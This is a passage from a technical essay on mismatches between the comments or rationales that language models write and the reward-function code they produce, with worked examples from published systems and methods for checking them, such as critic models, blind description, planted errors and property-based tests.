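where b is a bonus that climbs from 0 to 1 over the last 10 centimetres to the left hand. The code then adds exp(catch/0.2) to the total reward.

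The catch term is largest when the object is at zero distance from both hands. The raw score is then −1 + 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the term is exp(−7.5), or about 0.0006. At 10 centimetres from each hand, the raw score is about −4.1 and the term is roughly a billionth. The position and orientation terms can each reach 1. Even if a different sign in that line made the bonus grow with distance, the catch term would never exceed about 0.003.

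The raw score alone would have worked as described, since it rises steeply as the object nears the hands. But the code applies a second exponential to it, and because the score is always well below zero, the result stays close to zero. The weight of 1.5, commented "More weight for right hand penalty", does make the right-hand distance count for more within the raw score. But it also makes the term's maximum 12 times smaller than it would have been with a weight of 1, which was already only exp(−5), about 0.007.

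### Comments about what changed

The six kinds of claim defined earlier each concern a single program. A model that revises a reward also writes comments about how the new code differs from the old, and a reader needs both versions to check those comments.

RF-Agent's instruction to change only the parameters produced a clear error of this kind. The comment on the revised goal term describes "a larger range", but the revision shrank the range in which the term gives any guidance from 0.5 metres to 0.3. The term is max(0, 1 − d/0.5) in the parent and max(0, 1 − d/0.3) in the revision, where d is the object's distance to the goal. An object 0.4 metres from the goal earned 0.2 before and earns nothing now. The comment is also wrong if "range" means the values the term can take, since those run from 0 to 1 in both versions.

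A comment in the revision of the structure is half right. It begins "Success bonus increased" and then mentions a tighter threshold. The threshold did tighten, from 0.1 metres to 0.05, but the bonus is still 1. Since the new code divides the total by 1.5, a success now contributes 0.67. The bonus hasn't grown relative to the graded goal term either, because the division applies to both.

Some comments refer to code that isn't there. The reward with the ineffective speed penalty sets `velocity_temp` to 1.0 with the comment "Reduced scaling for velocity", but never uses the variable. The reward with the vanishing catch term adds a tiny constant to each distance "to prevent log(0)", but contains no logarithm. The model probably carried both comments over from earlier versions of the code, where they made sense.

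Gao and colleagues make similar slips in the captions that explain each revision. For the revision based on a line of ancestors, they write that the model redefined the coefficients, but at least four of its five terms give the same numbers as the parent's. The model moved some constants into named variables, so the caption is true only if "redefined" refers to the layout of the code and not to a change in the reward.

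According to the caption for the combined reward, the key change was to delete the smoothness penalty and the variable `combined_hand_distance`. Neither name appears in the new code, but it still uses both quantities. The new proximity term adds up the two distances from hand to object, and the coordination reward now uses the distance between the hands, which the smoothness penalty measured. Bringing the hands from 0.3 metres apart to 0.2 adds 0.078 through the coordination reward, about 78 times the 0.001 it added in the parent. Someone who relied on the caption would wrongly conclude that the distance between the hands no longer mattered.

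A less clear case is the caption that describes the model as "normalizing" the penalty for uneven hands. Normalising a difference usually means dividing it by some typical size, so that the same difference counts for less when the distances are large. The code has the opposite effect, because it multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 with the hands' combined distance from the object. A difference of 0.3 metres gives a penalty of 0.075 when the combined distance is 0.3 metres, and 0.3 when it is 1.2 metres or more. But "normalised" also commonly means scaled to between 0 and 1, as this factor is, so it remains undecided whether the caption matches the code.

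### A nested reward that is a plain sum

The reward with the reversed smoothness term also lacks the structure described in its design idea, "a nested reward structure focusing on progressive subtasks of grasping and passing the object". In a nested reward, such as the Lego-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues, the later stage counts only after the earlier one. This code adds 0.5 for each hand within 5 centimetres of the object, 1 if the object is within 10 centimetres of the goal, and the smoothness term, with none of these depending on the others. An object that lands at the goal therefore earns the full goal reward even if no hand is near it.

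The idea also mentions "rewarding successful transitions", but the code adds no reward for the transition itself. When an object passes from the left hand to the right, the code gives 0.5 when it is near the left hand beforehand and 0.5 when it is near the right hand afterwards. Keeping both hands within 5 centimetres of the object earns 1. This favours holding on with both hands over letting go, so only the goal reward can make the pass worthwhile.

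According to the caption, this revision introduces "a grasping angle". Taken literally, that is false, because the function receives positions and one velocity and computes no angle. Gao and colleagues may have used "angle" to mean a point of view, in which case they claimed only that grasping is new.

### Labels in the training record

A wrong label in the dictionary of named terms doesn't affect the policy, but the model then writes the next reward using a false training record.

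In the reward with the vanishing catch term, the entries `reward_position` and `reward_catch` both return the catch score, and the actual position score appears nowhere. This fault depends on a single variable name, so it is worth confirming in the repository before relying on it.

The entries would be misleading even with the right label, because they contain the raw scores from before the final exponentials, while the total uses the values after them. When an object is exactly at the goal and 10 centimetres from each hand, the position term adds 1 to the total and the catch term adds about a billionth. The record shows −4.1 under "catch" and, because of the wrong label, −4.1 under "position" as well. The prompt that accompanies such records includes advice that a term much larger or smaller than the others may hinder learning. A model that followed this advice would probably treat the catch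 term as dominant, although it is the only term that adds almost nothing to the total.

### Cases from other systems

Other published rewards contain similar mismatches, including two described earlier. One is in the early version of Eureka's `distance_reward`, which has a direction error if the name implies a reward for closeness. The other is in the "stages" of Text2Reward's cube-lifting reward.

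*REvolve* prints its best reward for a simulated car, and the steering term is a borderline case. The comment describes smooth driving as "small variations in consecutive steering actions". The code takes the standard deviation of a list of steering actions, which measures how far they spread around their average and ignores their order. A driver who turns the wheel steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 in five equal steps changes the steering by 0.2 at each step, while one who jerks it back and forth between −0.2 and 0.2 changes it by 0.4. Yet the standard deviation is 0.34 for the steady driver and 0.2 for the jerky one, so the code scores the jerky driver as smoother.

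The phrase "variations in consecutive actions" is ambiguous. Most readers would probably take it to mean the change from one action to the next, which would make the claim false. But it could also mean the spread within a run of consecutive actions, and the claim would then be true, since the standard deviation is a natural measure of spread. Under the rule for vague claims, the verdict is undecided.

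A formula that fits the first meaning appears in *DrEureka* (2024), which uses a language model to help transfer skills from simulation to real robots. The paper includes a reward that Eureka produced for forward walking without a safety instruction. One of its terms, called "Action smoothness", equals −0.25 times the size of the difference between the current action and the previous one. On the two steering patterns, the penalty would be 0.05 per step for the steady driver and 0.1 for the jerky one. The term requires the previous action as an input, which RF-Agent's two-handed rewards don't have.

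The same car reward in *REvolve* also contains an accurate comment about structure, "giving precedence to penalties", which the code implements with separate cases. If there is a collision penalty, the total is that penalty alone, so smooth steering or a good position can't offset it. The code adds up the terms only when neither the collision penalty nor the inactivity penalty applies. So a model can write a comment about priority and then code that carries it out, at least when the priority is a simple condition.

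### How often it happens

These cases show that false descriptions occur in published reward code, including code its authors chose to display, but not how often they occur.

By a rough tally, at least nine of the twelve rewards in Gao and colleagues' appendix contain a comment, name or design idea that misdescribes the code. Two more have arguable faults: the combined reward, with its "uneven movement", and the ant reward that multiplies heading by speed. Only the ant reward with the correct potential difference seems free of errors. These counts don't establish an error rate of 75%, because five of the nine share the smoothness term based on the distance between the hands. Four of those five are a parent reward and its direct revisions, so they amount to one error that the model copied. The twelve rewards also cover only two tasks, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote those for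 the hands. Newer and larger models may well do better.

Selection biases the tally in another direction, because six of the rewards were included for having trained good policies. A misdescribed term that ruined training would rarely survive the search, while a harmless one would. The published winners therefore probably underrepresent mismatches that damage training, and they provide little evidence about the hundreds of rewards that the search discarded.

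Published error rates for generated rewards mostly measure failures other than mismatches. Sun and colleagues compared four systems by how often the generated reward code failed to run. Text2Reward had the highest rate, often because the model used undefined variables or ignored the required template. L2R (short for "language to rewards"), in which the model only chooses coefficients for ready-made reward terms, had the lowest. The false descriptions above would not raise these rates, because a misnamed term still runs without error. L2R's approach might also reduce some mismatches, because people write and name each term once and can check them, but the model could still misdescribe which term matters most.

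Research on generated code in general comes somewhat closer. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts faulty programs from three language models into ten categories by hand and reports the share of samples in each. One category, "misinterpretation", covers code that departs from the intention of the prompt. It would include a program that does the wrong thing even if its comments describe that behaviour accurately, and leave out a program that does what the user asked but has a false comment. The programs are also ordinary software, not rewards. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which covers rewards for the game Minecraft, does identify misunderstandings of the task as a source of errors in generated rewards, and uses a second model to look for them.

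Xu and colleagues compared documentation with code and confirmed by hand that at least 11% of documented functions had inconsistencies. But those functions come from established open-source projects, where the documentation has had years of readers. A rationale that a model wrote just before the code has had no readers, so the rate for reward functions could easily be higher. It could also be lower, since reward functions are short and the same model writes both the rationale and the code.

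A proper count of mismatches would start from rewards sampled before any selection by training score, across many tasks and several current models. Two people would split each rationale into claims and judge them independently, and an error carried over into a revision would count only once. The count would also need to record how much each false claim matters, because a mistake about a smoothness penalty worth 0.003 is much less serious than a closeness term with the wrong sign.

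## Asking a language model whether the two agree

People take a long time to judge whether a text accurately describes a program. Xu and colleagues spent 5 to 15 minutes on each function their software flagged, even though the software highlighted the suspect lines and explained the suspicion. A language model takes seconds and adds little cost. Gao and colleagues have the model read every finished reward twice more, which costs about 7 cents for a whole search on the ant task at the token prices they quote. The training in such a search takes about nine hours.

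The value of a favourable review depends on which errors the reviewer catches, and on how often it objects to text that is true.

### A critic inside the design loop

*Auto MC-Reward*, the system for Minecraft, uses GPT-4 in three roles. A designer writes the reward function, a critic reviews it before training, and an analyser studies the trained agent's failures and suggests changes. The designer must begin each function with comments that explain its reasoning, and add more comments every few lines. These comments are partly meant to help the critic.

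The critic receives the function, the task, a description of the inputs and some facts about the game, such as the names of common blocks. It checks whether the code matches the designer's thoughts, meets the design requirements and takes the game facts into account. It writes out its reasoning, gives one verdict on the whole function and adds a critique if the function fails. The designer then revises the function and the critic reviews it again, for up to three reviews in total. In the published pseudocode, if the function fails the third review, the designer revises it once more and the new version goes into training without being reviewed.

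The critic's instructions exempt it from checking whether the reward meets the task description, which keeps it close to the narrower question of whether the text accurately describes the code. Another instruction, as printed, lets the critic judge a line by its comment, "but do only rely on the comments". A "not" is presumably missing after "do". If it was also missing from the prompt GPT-4 received, the critic could rely on comments alone, which lets false comments through.

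The paper illustrates the critic's use with a penalty for lava. Suppose the designer adds the penalty, but the code looks up "magma" and the block's name in the game is "lava". The lookup never finds anything, so the penalty never applies. The code runs without error, but the comment about lava is false. A reviewer with the list of block names can spot this. The example is hypothetical, though, and the paper doesn't report how many mismatches the critic actually caught.

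It reports training results instead. Adding the critic raised the share of successful diamond searches from 35.1% to 40.5% without the analyser, and from 43.1% to 45.2% with it. The table gives no spread, so the second gain could be chance. Either gain could also come from repaired syntax or better use of the game facts, which would make the reward work better without making any comment more accurate.

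One of the printed rewards for the diamond task also has a comment that does not match its code. The comment describes a penalty if the agent "is close to lava", but the code applies the penalty whenever lava is among the visible blocks, which can be up to 64 metres away. Lava at 50 metres therefore counts as much as lava at 1 metre, and the agent can escape the penalty by looking elsewhere. In an earlier round of the same task, the agent did learn to turn its view up or down until the lava disappeared from sight. A reader who relied on the comment would not expect this, because looking away does not move the agent further from lava.

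To stop that behaviour, the printed reward also penalises looking too far up or down. A comment in the code describes this penalty accurately, but the designer's thoughts at the top of the function mention only the diamond, health and detecting threats. The penalty they omit is the strongest of the graded terms. A step towards the diamond adds 1, a bad viewing angle subtracts 2, and the code multiplies the sign of the sum by 0.1. Such a step therefore earns -0.1 instead of 0.1 if the agent is looking too far up or down. It is unclear how the critic judged this function, or whether this was the last version it saw.

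### Writing the description again

RF-Agent replaces the design idea instead of judging it. Once the code runs, the model receives the old idea, the code and a statement that the idea does not fully represent what the function does. The model must then describe the function again in fewer than four sentences, with a suggestion to cover the terms, the observations they use and how the code combines them.

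Gao and colleagues print the text before and after this step for one reward, the parent in the object-passing task. The claims in each version compare with the code as follows.

| Subject | Old idea | New description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object near the goal | Only a success bonus | Graded closeness and a bonus within a threshold | Omission repaired |
| Hands near the object | Rewarded | Rewarded | True in both |
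| Balance between the hands | "Synchronization of hand movements" | Penalises "uneven movements" | False in both |
| Smoothness | Penalises "excessive movement" | "Smoothness penalty to promote fluid motion" | False in both |
| Combination | Not mentioned | Sum of the terms | True |

Gao and colleagues rightly conclude that the new description summarises the reward more comprehensively, because it includes the graded goal term that the old idea left out. But it still contains both false claims about movement, although the two terms depend only on distances.

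The instructions may have encouraged this. They include a hint to refer to the old design idea, which they describe as incomplete but never as possibly wrong. A model that follows them will tend to add to the old text and keep its claims. The phrase "fluid hand coordination" appears in both versions.

The code's own comments seem to have had a stronger influence. The old idea doesn't mention "hand balance", "uneven" movement or a "smoothness penalty", but the comments and variable names contain all three. The new description reads like a good summary of the comments. Removing the hint would probably not have been enough, because the model would still have seen a line labelled as a smoothness penalty. This is a single example from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have ignored the label.

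Gao and colleagues also tested what the rewriting contributes to the search. They removed the rewriting, the initial design idea, or both, and scored the best reward the search then found. For Allegro Hand, the robot hand that turns an object, the score is how many times in a row the hand reaches a target orientation.

| Idea before the code | Rewriting after the code | Ant | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
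| Yes | Yes | 6.22 | 22.52 |
| Yes | No | 5.94 | 18.55 |
| No | Yes | 5.08 | 18.07 |
| No | No | 4.96 | 14.64 |

On the ant, the rewriting step makes little difference. The drop from 6.22 to 5.94 is less than a third of the main experiment's standard deviation of 0.90. On Allegro Hand, the drop is about 4 points against a standard deviation of 1.83, and the step helps by a similar amount with or without an initial idea. Those standard deviations come from retraining on the final reward with five random seeds. They don't measure how much the result would vary across repeated searches, so even the larger drop is less certain than it looks.

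The scores measure how useful the text is to the search, and nobody scored its accuracy. A fuller description could help the model design its next reward by mentioning a term the model would otherwise overlook, even if the description misnames another term.

In RF-Agent's second review, the model imagines how an expert would perform the task, then rates from −1 to 1 how closely the reward resembles that performance. The rating helps decide which rewards the search develops further. It concerns how good the reward is, not whether the design idea matches the code. Because the prompt includes the design idea as well as the code, an attractive idea could raise the rating of a reward that doesn't carry it out.

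### False alarms and missed errors

Research on ordinary software has come closer to measuring whether a model can judge a match. It uses three standard measures. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's complaints that are correct. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. *F1* combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

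Xu and colleagues labelled 52 Python functions by hand to test variants of DocPrism, their checker. Their reported rates imply that six of the functions had documentation that misdescribed the code. When they simply asked the model Llama 3.1 for inconsistencies, it flagged 49 functions, including all six, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the flags. Its recall was 1, but its precision was 6/49, or 0.12, and its F1 was 0.22.

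DocPrism flagged seven functions, five of them correctly, for a precision of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.77. The paper also lists its recall as 0.71, which is probably an error because it is inconsistent with that F1. A recall of 0.83, or five out of six, fits both the listed F1 and the listed accuracy.

DocPrism's headline result is a cut in the share of flagged functions from 98% to 14%. The 98% comes from a more elaborate prompt than the one with the F1 of 0.22. The elaborate prompt defined three kinds of inconsistency and told the model not to report undocumented details. This hardly helped, since 28% of the inconsistencies the model reported still concerned such details and its F1 was 0.21.

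DocPrism works better because it gives those complaints somewhere to go. The model fills in a form in a fixed order:

1. It summarises the documentation, then the code.
2. It answers whether some documented behaviour is missing from the code. If so, it quotes the passage and explains.
3. It answers whether the code correctly implements what the documentation describes, again with quotations.
4. It answers whether some code is undocumented, and lists it.

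Ordinary software then deletes the last answer and reports the rest. The model doesn't have to remember a definition or leave anything out, because each question is next to the space for its answer. Xu and colleagues also tried having the model label each complaint by kind, then deleting one kind. That left 48% of the functions flagged, partly because the model had labelled missing details as contradictions.

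On the larger set of 1,991 functions, DocPrism flagged 17%, and 63% of the flagged functions had a real error. Nobody labelled the functions it passed, so its recall on this set is unknown. With the newer GPT-4.1, the same form flagged 17 to 24%, depending on the programming language. Current models are stronger than either and may reason about code more reliably, but the tendency to report every missing detail persisted from the older model to GPT-4.1.

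A reviewer of rewards could use the same form with two changes. First, the form should keep the answer about undocumented code but ask the narrower question from the completeness condition, which is whether any term that the text omits could change which of two realistic behaviours earns more. Second, the question about correct implementation should be split up, since Xu and colleagues found it vague because "correctly implement" covers missing behaviour as well as contradictions. The reviewer could use the six kinds of claim to write more exact questions, such as "Which inputs affect this term?" and "If speed rises and nothing else changes, does the total rise?"

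In their analysis, nearly half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning about the code or the text. Another 35% arose because the function called other functions that the model could not see. In one example, the function was supposed to print "bug information" according to its documentation, and the code printed the result of a function called `info`. The model reported a mismatch because it had no access to what `info` returned.

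The reviewing model should also receive the part of the simulator that computes the observations the reward uses, as the designer does. Without the simulator's definition of the ant's "potential", for example, the reward code doesn't show which order of subtraction rewards progress.

### Checking a comment after an edit

Many comments become false when someone edits the code beneath them. *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects and repairs such comments. A small classifier takes the old and new versions of a Java method, along with the old comment, and decides whether the edit has made the comment false. A language model writes a corrected comment only when the classifier finds a problem. Since most edits leave the comment true, this takes about 36% less time than using a large model for both steps. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.895, and human evaluators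 judged 65% of the repaired comments successful.

A system that revises rewards has the same three inputs every time it edits a parent reward. If a repair replaces torque with velocity but leaves the comment unchanged, comparing the two versions should reveal the error more easily than reading the new one alone. But a comment that was false from the start can pass every such check. The comment on RF-Agent's "smoothness" penalty, for example, was already false before RF-Agent halved the penalty's weight. The first reward in a series of revisions therefore needs a full review, and only later ones can rely on a check of what changed.

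Zhong and colleagues also found that many labels are wrong in a dataset widely used in this research, which is drawn from 1,518 Java projects. If a developer changed a method and its comment together, the dataset automatically labels the old comment inconsistent with the new code. Two of the researchers inspected 600 such pairs and judged that in 274, or 46%, the old comment was still true. In 219 of these, the developer had only added information to the comment or removed it, for example by dropping a mention of the primary key from a comment about deleting an account. In the rest, the developer had corrected spelling, changed capitals or reworded the comment.

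An earlier human check of the dataset, which Xu and colleagues cite, found that 26 to 28% of the labels on inconsistent pairs were wrong. The two figures probably differ because people disagree about when an incomplete comment counts as false. Anyone who labels rationales for rewards will face the same problem and should decide how to treat omissions before starting.

Zhong and colleagues cleaned the data by removing trivial edits and letting three language models vote on the remaining pairs, which left 22,360 inconsistent cases. Any score on the cleaned set therefore partly measures agreement with those three models.

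### Hiding the names

If labels can mislead a reviewer, as the rewritten RF-Agent description suggests, the obvious remedy is to withhold them. One way to do this takes four steps.

1. Delete the comments and docstrings, and rename the reward terms `t1`, `t2` and so on. Keep the simulator's names for the inputs, because the reviewer must know whether a variable is a position or a velocity.
2. Ask a model to describe each term without showing it the rationale. The description should state which inputs the term uses, what makes it rise, where it levels off and how far it can move the total.
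3. Split the rationale into claims, and include those implied by the original names of the terms.
4. Give a second model the claims and the blind descriptions. Ask it to mark each claim true, false or undecided, and to list any term that no claim covers.

In the parent reward, the "smoothness" line would become `t5 = 0.01 * norm(left_hand_pos - right_hand_pos)`, which the code subtracts from the total. Nothing in this code suggests smoothness, so a model given only this would probably describe a penalty proportional to the distance between the hands. Comparing that description with the claim "promotes fluid motion" makes the error easy to see.

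DocPrism's form also begins with separate summaries, but the model can see the documentation when it summarises the code and can borrow from it. In the test on 52 functions, Xu and colleagues added such summaries to the version that labels complaints by kind. Precision fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and recall from 0.83 to 0.33. The evidence is weak because the test had only six real errors, but it gives no reason to think that asking for a summary is enough when the labels stay visible.

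With blind description, the first model can misread the formula, and the second can't correct the mistake because it isn't given the code. If the second model returns "false", a person or a program should check the original line of code before anyone changes the reward.

Using a different model for the review may also help. In *Auto MC-Reward*, GPT-4 reviews what GPT-4 wrote. A model that confuses −exp(−x) with exp(−x) when it writes a smoothness term could easily make the same mistake when it reads one. Models from different developers will share fewer such mistakes, though they have learned from much of the same text.

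The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20% of false claims and wrongly objects to 10% of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough to reject a claim, the three together miss fewer than 1% of the false claims but reject 27% of the true ones. A majority vote misses about 10% and wrongly rejects about 3%. If all three are misled by the same comment, they miss the same errors, and the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. So it makes sense to hide the labels before adding more reviewers.

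### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

The training results for Auto MC-Reward and RF-Agent don't show whether any of these measures works for rewards, because they don't measure how many mismatches the reviewer missed. A direct way to test this is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

The starting point is a reward whose rationale people have already verified. Take a corrected version of the walking robot's reward:

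r = min(v, 1) + 3·exp(−θ²/0.1) − 0.001·Στ²

Its rationale reads, "Above all stay upright. Faster is better up to 1 m/s. Use little energy." For speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and tilts up to 90 degrees, all these claims hold on the weak reading of "above all". A single edit to the code can make one of them false or leave the rationale incomplete.

| Kind of error | Edit to the code |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Replace the joint torques with joint speeds |
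| Direction | Add the energy term instead of subtracting it |
| Threshold | Change min(v, 1) to min(v, 3) |
| Relative importance | Reduce the upright weight from 3 to 0.3 |
| Completeness | Subtract 0.5 times the sideways speed |

Introducing a structural error requires a reward with stages. For example, one could remove the condition in Popov and colleagues' Lego-stacking reward that the arm must hold the brick before closeness to the stacking position earns reward.

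Each edit should be tested by running the old and new code on a range of realistic states to confirm that it has an effect. Changing min(v, 1) to min(v, 3), for example, does nothing for a robot that can't exceed 1 m/s, and a reviewer who ignores that change has missed little. The comments and names should stay as they were, so that they agree with each other and only the formula differs. If an edit makes a comment wrong but leaves the variable name intact, the reviewer can find the error by comparing the two, without understanding the code.

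The reviewer then receives damaged and intact versions in random order. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of planted errors it identifies. An error should count as identified only if the reviewer flags the altered claim, since a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise score 100%. The false alarm rate comes from the errors it reports in intact versions. Results should be kept separate for each kind of error, because a reviewer might find nearly every reversed sign but hardly any wrong quantities.

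A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Running the same test with names visible and with names hidden would also measure how much the names mislead the reviewer.

Precision in such a test doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the tester decides how many rationales contain errors. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of the rationales that contain errors and 10% of those that don't. If half the rationales in the test contain errors, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 11% do, the lower bound that Xu and colleagues found for ordinary documented functions, about half of its flags are correct.

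Artificial errors may also differ from the ones that models and programmers make. Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA, a language model trained on the Java dataset of old comments paired with new code. On pairs from that dataset, 83% of its complaints were correct by their count. On comments and code that actually occur together, it flagged all 500 Java functions, and only 8% of the complaints they sampled were correct. For DocPrism, which had no such training, the share of correct complaints fell from 78% to 58%.

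That result matters for systems that use planted errors as training material. *SemOPT* (2026) trains a checker for objective code, the code that defines what an optimiser should maximise or minimise, on deliberately damaged programs. Whoever damages a program knows exactly what is wrong with it, so the labels take little effort to produce and avoid the guesswork of the Java dataset. But a checker trained this way may learn to recognise the style of the damage, so it needs a final test on errors that nobody planted.

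The false descriptions in Gao and colleagues' appendix could form a small test of this sort. They include a distance labelled as smoothness, an exponential with one minus sign too many and a penalty that a later line cancels. Some are harder for a reader to spot than a simple planted error. To see that the catch term is negligible, a reviewer has to notice the second exponential and work out the largest value the term can take. A language model may get this right, but running the function with the object at zero distance from both hands gives that value directly.

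## Testing each stated term by running the code

Systems that write rewards already run the code before training, but only to see whether it works. In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, each new reward function must pass "basic unit tests" that check whether it runs without an error and returns output of the right shape and type. If it fails, the model repairs it. These tests don't check whether a term does what it is meant to do, so a term with the wrong sign can pass.

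Older research on ordinary code suggests that such tests can miss many errors. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had language models write *postconditions*, statements that must be true of a function's output whenever it finishes successfully. They measured how many faulty programs each kind rejected. On small Python problems, checks of the output's type rejected 14% of the errors GPT-3.5 had made in its solutions, while equations for the output's value rejected 82%. Most claims in a rationale are more specific than a type check but less specific than an equation, because they imply how the reward should change from one state to another without giving its value.

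### From a claim to a test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the rationale, comments and term names into claims.
2. Write each claim as a *property*, a condition that the reward must meet in every state within a given range. Work from the text, before reading the code.
3. Choose the states. Cover the range of each input, both sides of any number in the claim, and behaviour the designer doesn't want, such as falling.
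4. Run the code on these states and check the properties.
5. Report each failure as a *counterexample*: the inputs, the rewards they produced and the claim they contradict.

For the two-legged robot whose rationale reads "Above all stay upright, walk at about 1 m/s, use little energy", the test program could look like this, with E for the sum of squared torques:

```
reward(v, tilt, E) = v + 0.5*exp(-tilt^2/0.1) - 0.001*E

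speeds = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2         (m/s)
tilts  = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0     (radians)
Es     = 0, 100, 200, 300, 400

# stay upright (must also be strictly greater at least once)
for every v and E, and neighbouring tilts a < b:
    check reward(v, a, E) >= reward(v, b, E)

# use little energy (same)
for every v and tilt, and neighbouring E values a < b:
    check reward(v, tilt, a) >= reward(v, tilt, b)

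# about 1 m/s
for every tilt and E:
    best = the v with the highest reward
    check 0.7 <= best <= 1.3

# above all upright
for every E:
    check reward(0, 0, E) > reward(2, 1.0, E)
```

Working through the checks gives these results.

| Claim | Checks | Failures | First counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay upright | 100 | 0 | none |
| Use little energy | 100 | 0 | none |
| About 1 m/s | 25 | 25 | Upright with E = 0: 1.5 at 1 m/s, 2.5 at 2 m/s |
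| Above all upright | 5 | 5 | With E = 0: 0.5 upright and still, 2.0 leaning at 2 m/s |

Both claims are false. The two counterexamples describe impossible states, since no robot walks at 2 m/s with zero torque, but the same checks also fail at every other value of E, including realistic ones. The claims that passed were tested only on this grid, and a pass doesn't show that a term has much influence.

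### Direction and dependence

The first two checks in the program are *direction tests*, which change one input, hold the others fixed and compare the rewards. They find reversed signs, such as the one in RF-Agent's smoothness term, which rises with the object's speed.

The inputs held fixed in one test also need to be varied in others. For example, the ant reward that multiplies heading by speed favours the intended heading while the ant moves forward but reverses that preference when it moves backward, so a tester who tries only positive speeds will miss the reversal.

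Direction tests can pass even when the term measures the wrong quantity. Suppose a term penalises joint speed, but its comment describes a penalty on jerky motion. If the tester makes the motion both jerkier and faster, the penalty grows and the test passes.

A *dependence test* catches this by changing something the term should ignore. For RF-Agent's "smoothness" penalty, the tester can compare two states in which both hands are still but the gap between them differs. The penalty differs too, so it doesn't measure movement. The tester can also change only the quantity named in the claim. That is impossible here because the function receives no velocities or past positions, which is enough to refute the claim. Dependence tests can show that a term uses the wrong quantity but not that it has the wrong sign, and they cover only the inputs the tester thinks to vary.

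### Thresholds and preconditions

A test of a claim that contains a number should include states on both sides of that number. The corrected walking reward contains min(v, 1), and its rationale reads "faster is better up to 1 m/s". Going from 0.9 to 1.0 m/s adds 0.1 to the reward, and going from 1.0 to 1.1 adds nothing, which matches the rationale. If someone changed the code to min(v, 3), the second step would also add 0.1 and the test would fail. Comparing only 0.5 and 1.0 m/s would miss this change, because the reward rises by 0.5 in both versions.

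The same kind of test works when the text gives only a rough limit. The Minecraft reward described earlier has a comment about lava that is "close", but the code applies the same penalty at 1 metre and at 50. Threshold tests miss errors far from the threshold, such as a speed bonus that resumes at 2 m/s, unless the tester also scans the rest of the range.

To test a claim about order, such as "lifting counts only after the grasp", the tester turns off the precondition, varies the later step, and checks that the reward doesn't change. GPT-4's cube-lifting reward fails this test because raising the cube earns reward even with the grasp variable set to 0.

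The result of this *gating test* can depend on how the tester makes the precondition false, so it helps to do this in several physically different ways. The flawed version of the Lego reward passes if the tester represents "not grasped" with a brick lying the right way up, but fails if the brick lies upside down.

### Removing terms and checking labels

A *removal test* sets one term to zero and checks whether this changes which of two states earns more reward. The walking robot's upright gait at 1.0 m/s earned more than its upright gait at 1.1 m/s in the earlier comparison. Without the energy penalty, the faster gait earns more (1.6 versus 1.5), so a rationale that left out energy would be incomplete.

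The test also finds dead terms, such as RF-Agent's catch term. Comparing states is better than looking at the total alone, because a constant bonus raises every total without changing the order of any two states. (If a fall ends the episode, though, such a bonus does reward staying up.)

Removal tests don't show whether an influential term measures the right thing. They can also make a useful term appear to have no effect. Removing a penalty for falling changes nothing if the tested states include no falls, and when two terms do nearly the same job, removing either one may leave the order unchanged.

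A *label test* checks the record of named terms. The entries should add up to the total, and each should change with the quantity it names. In the printed reward with the catch term, the "position" and "catch" entries both hold the raw catch score, so the entries don't add up to the total. If the code had only swapped the two labels, the sum would still be right. To detect a swap, the tester can move the goal while keeping the object and hands in place. Only the position entry should change, but in this code neither does.

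Checking whether the entries add up to the total can also raise false alarms. One RF-Agent revision divides the total by 1.5, so its entries may not add up even if every label is correct. Text2Reward's functions return only a single number, so a tester has to edit the code to examine individual terms.

### Random inputs and related inputs

A grid chosen by hand has gaps. *Property-based testing* fills some of them by generating many inputs automatically. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe it as an approximation to the statement

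for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, P is the property and pre(x) is the *precondition*, which is true of inputs the program should accept. A *generator* draws such inputs, and an *oracle* checks whether each output satisfies the property. When a check fails, a Python library such as Hypothesis *shrinks* the input to a simpler one that still fails. For the walking robot, a failure at v = 1.83, tilt 0.41 and E = 266 might shrink to v = 2 with the other inputs at zero, showing that speed alone causes the failure.

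Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. If a property fails in a share p of the states and the draws are independent, the chance of missing every failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 0.6% for p = 5%, 37% for p = 1% and 90% for p = 0.1%. Reward code runs quickly, so the tester can make 10,000 draws instead, which reduces the 90% to less than 0.01%. But random draws from a continuous range almost never give a speed of exactly zero, so the tester should add special cases such as a motionless object, on which RF-Agent's "penalty for low speeds" has no effect.

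*Metamorphic testing* compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct reward for either state, only how the two should relate. A direction test is a simple case. Others come from physics:

- Reversing the signs of all four numbers in a quaternion should leave the reward unchanged, because the orientation is the same. RF-Agent's orientation term fails this test.
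- Moving the hands, object and goal together should leave a reward for their relative positions unchanged. The same term uses the direction from the simulator's origin to the hand. If the move turns that direction by 0.1 radians, a reward of 1 falls to 0.14.

Testing these two relations reveals quantities that depend on the wrong thing. Reversed signs go undetected, because a reward with its sign reversed is also unchanged when the whole scene moves.

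### Proving a claim for every input

A proof can rule out counterexamples that nobody tested. For short formulas, a derivative may be enough. The walking robot's reward rises with speed and falls with E at constant rates, which refutes the claim of a target speed and proves the claim about energy. The reward's derivative with respect to tilt is −10θ·exp(−θ²/0.1), which is negative for every tilt above zero, so reducing tilt always increases the reward.

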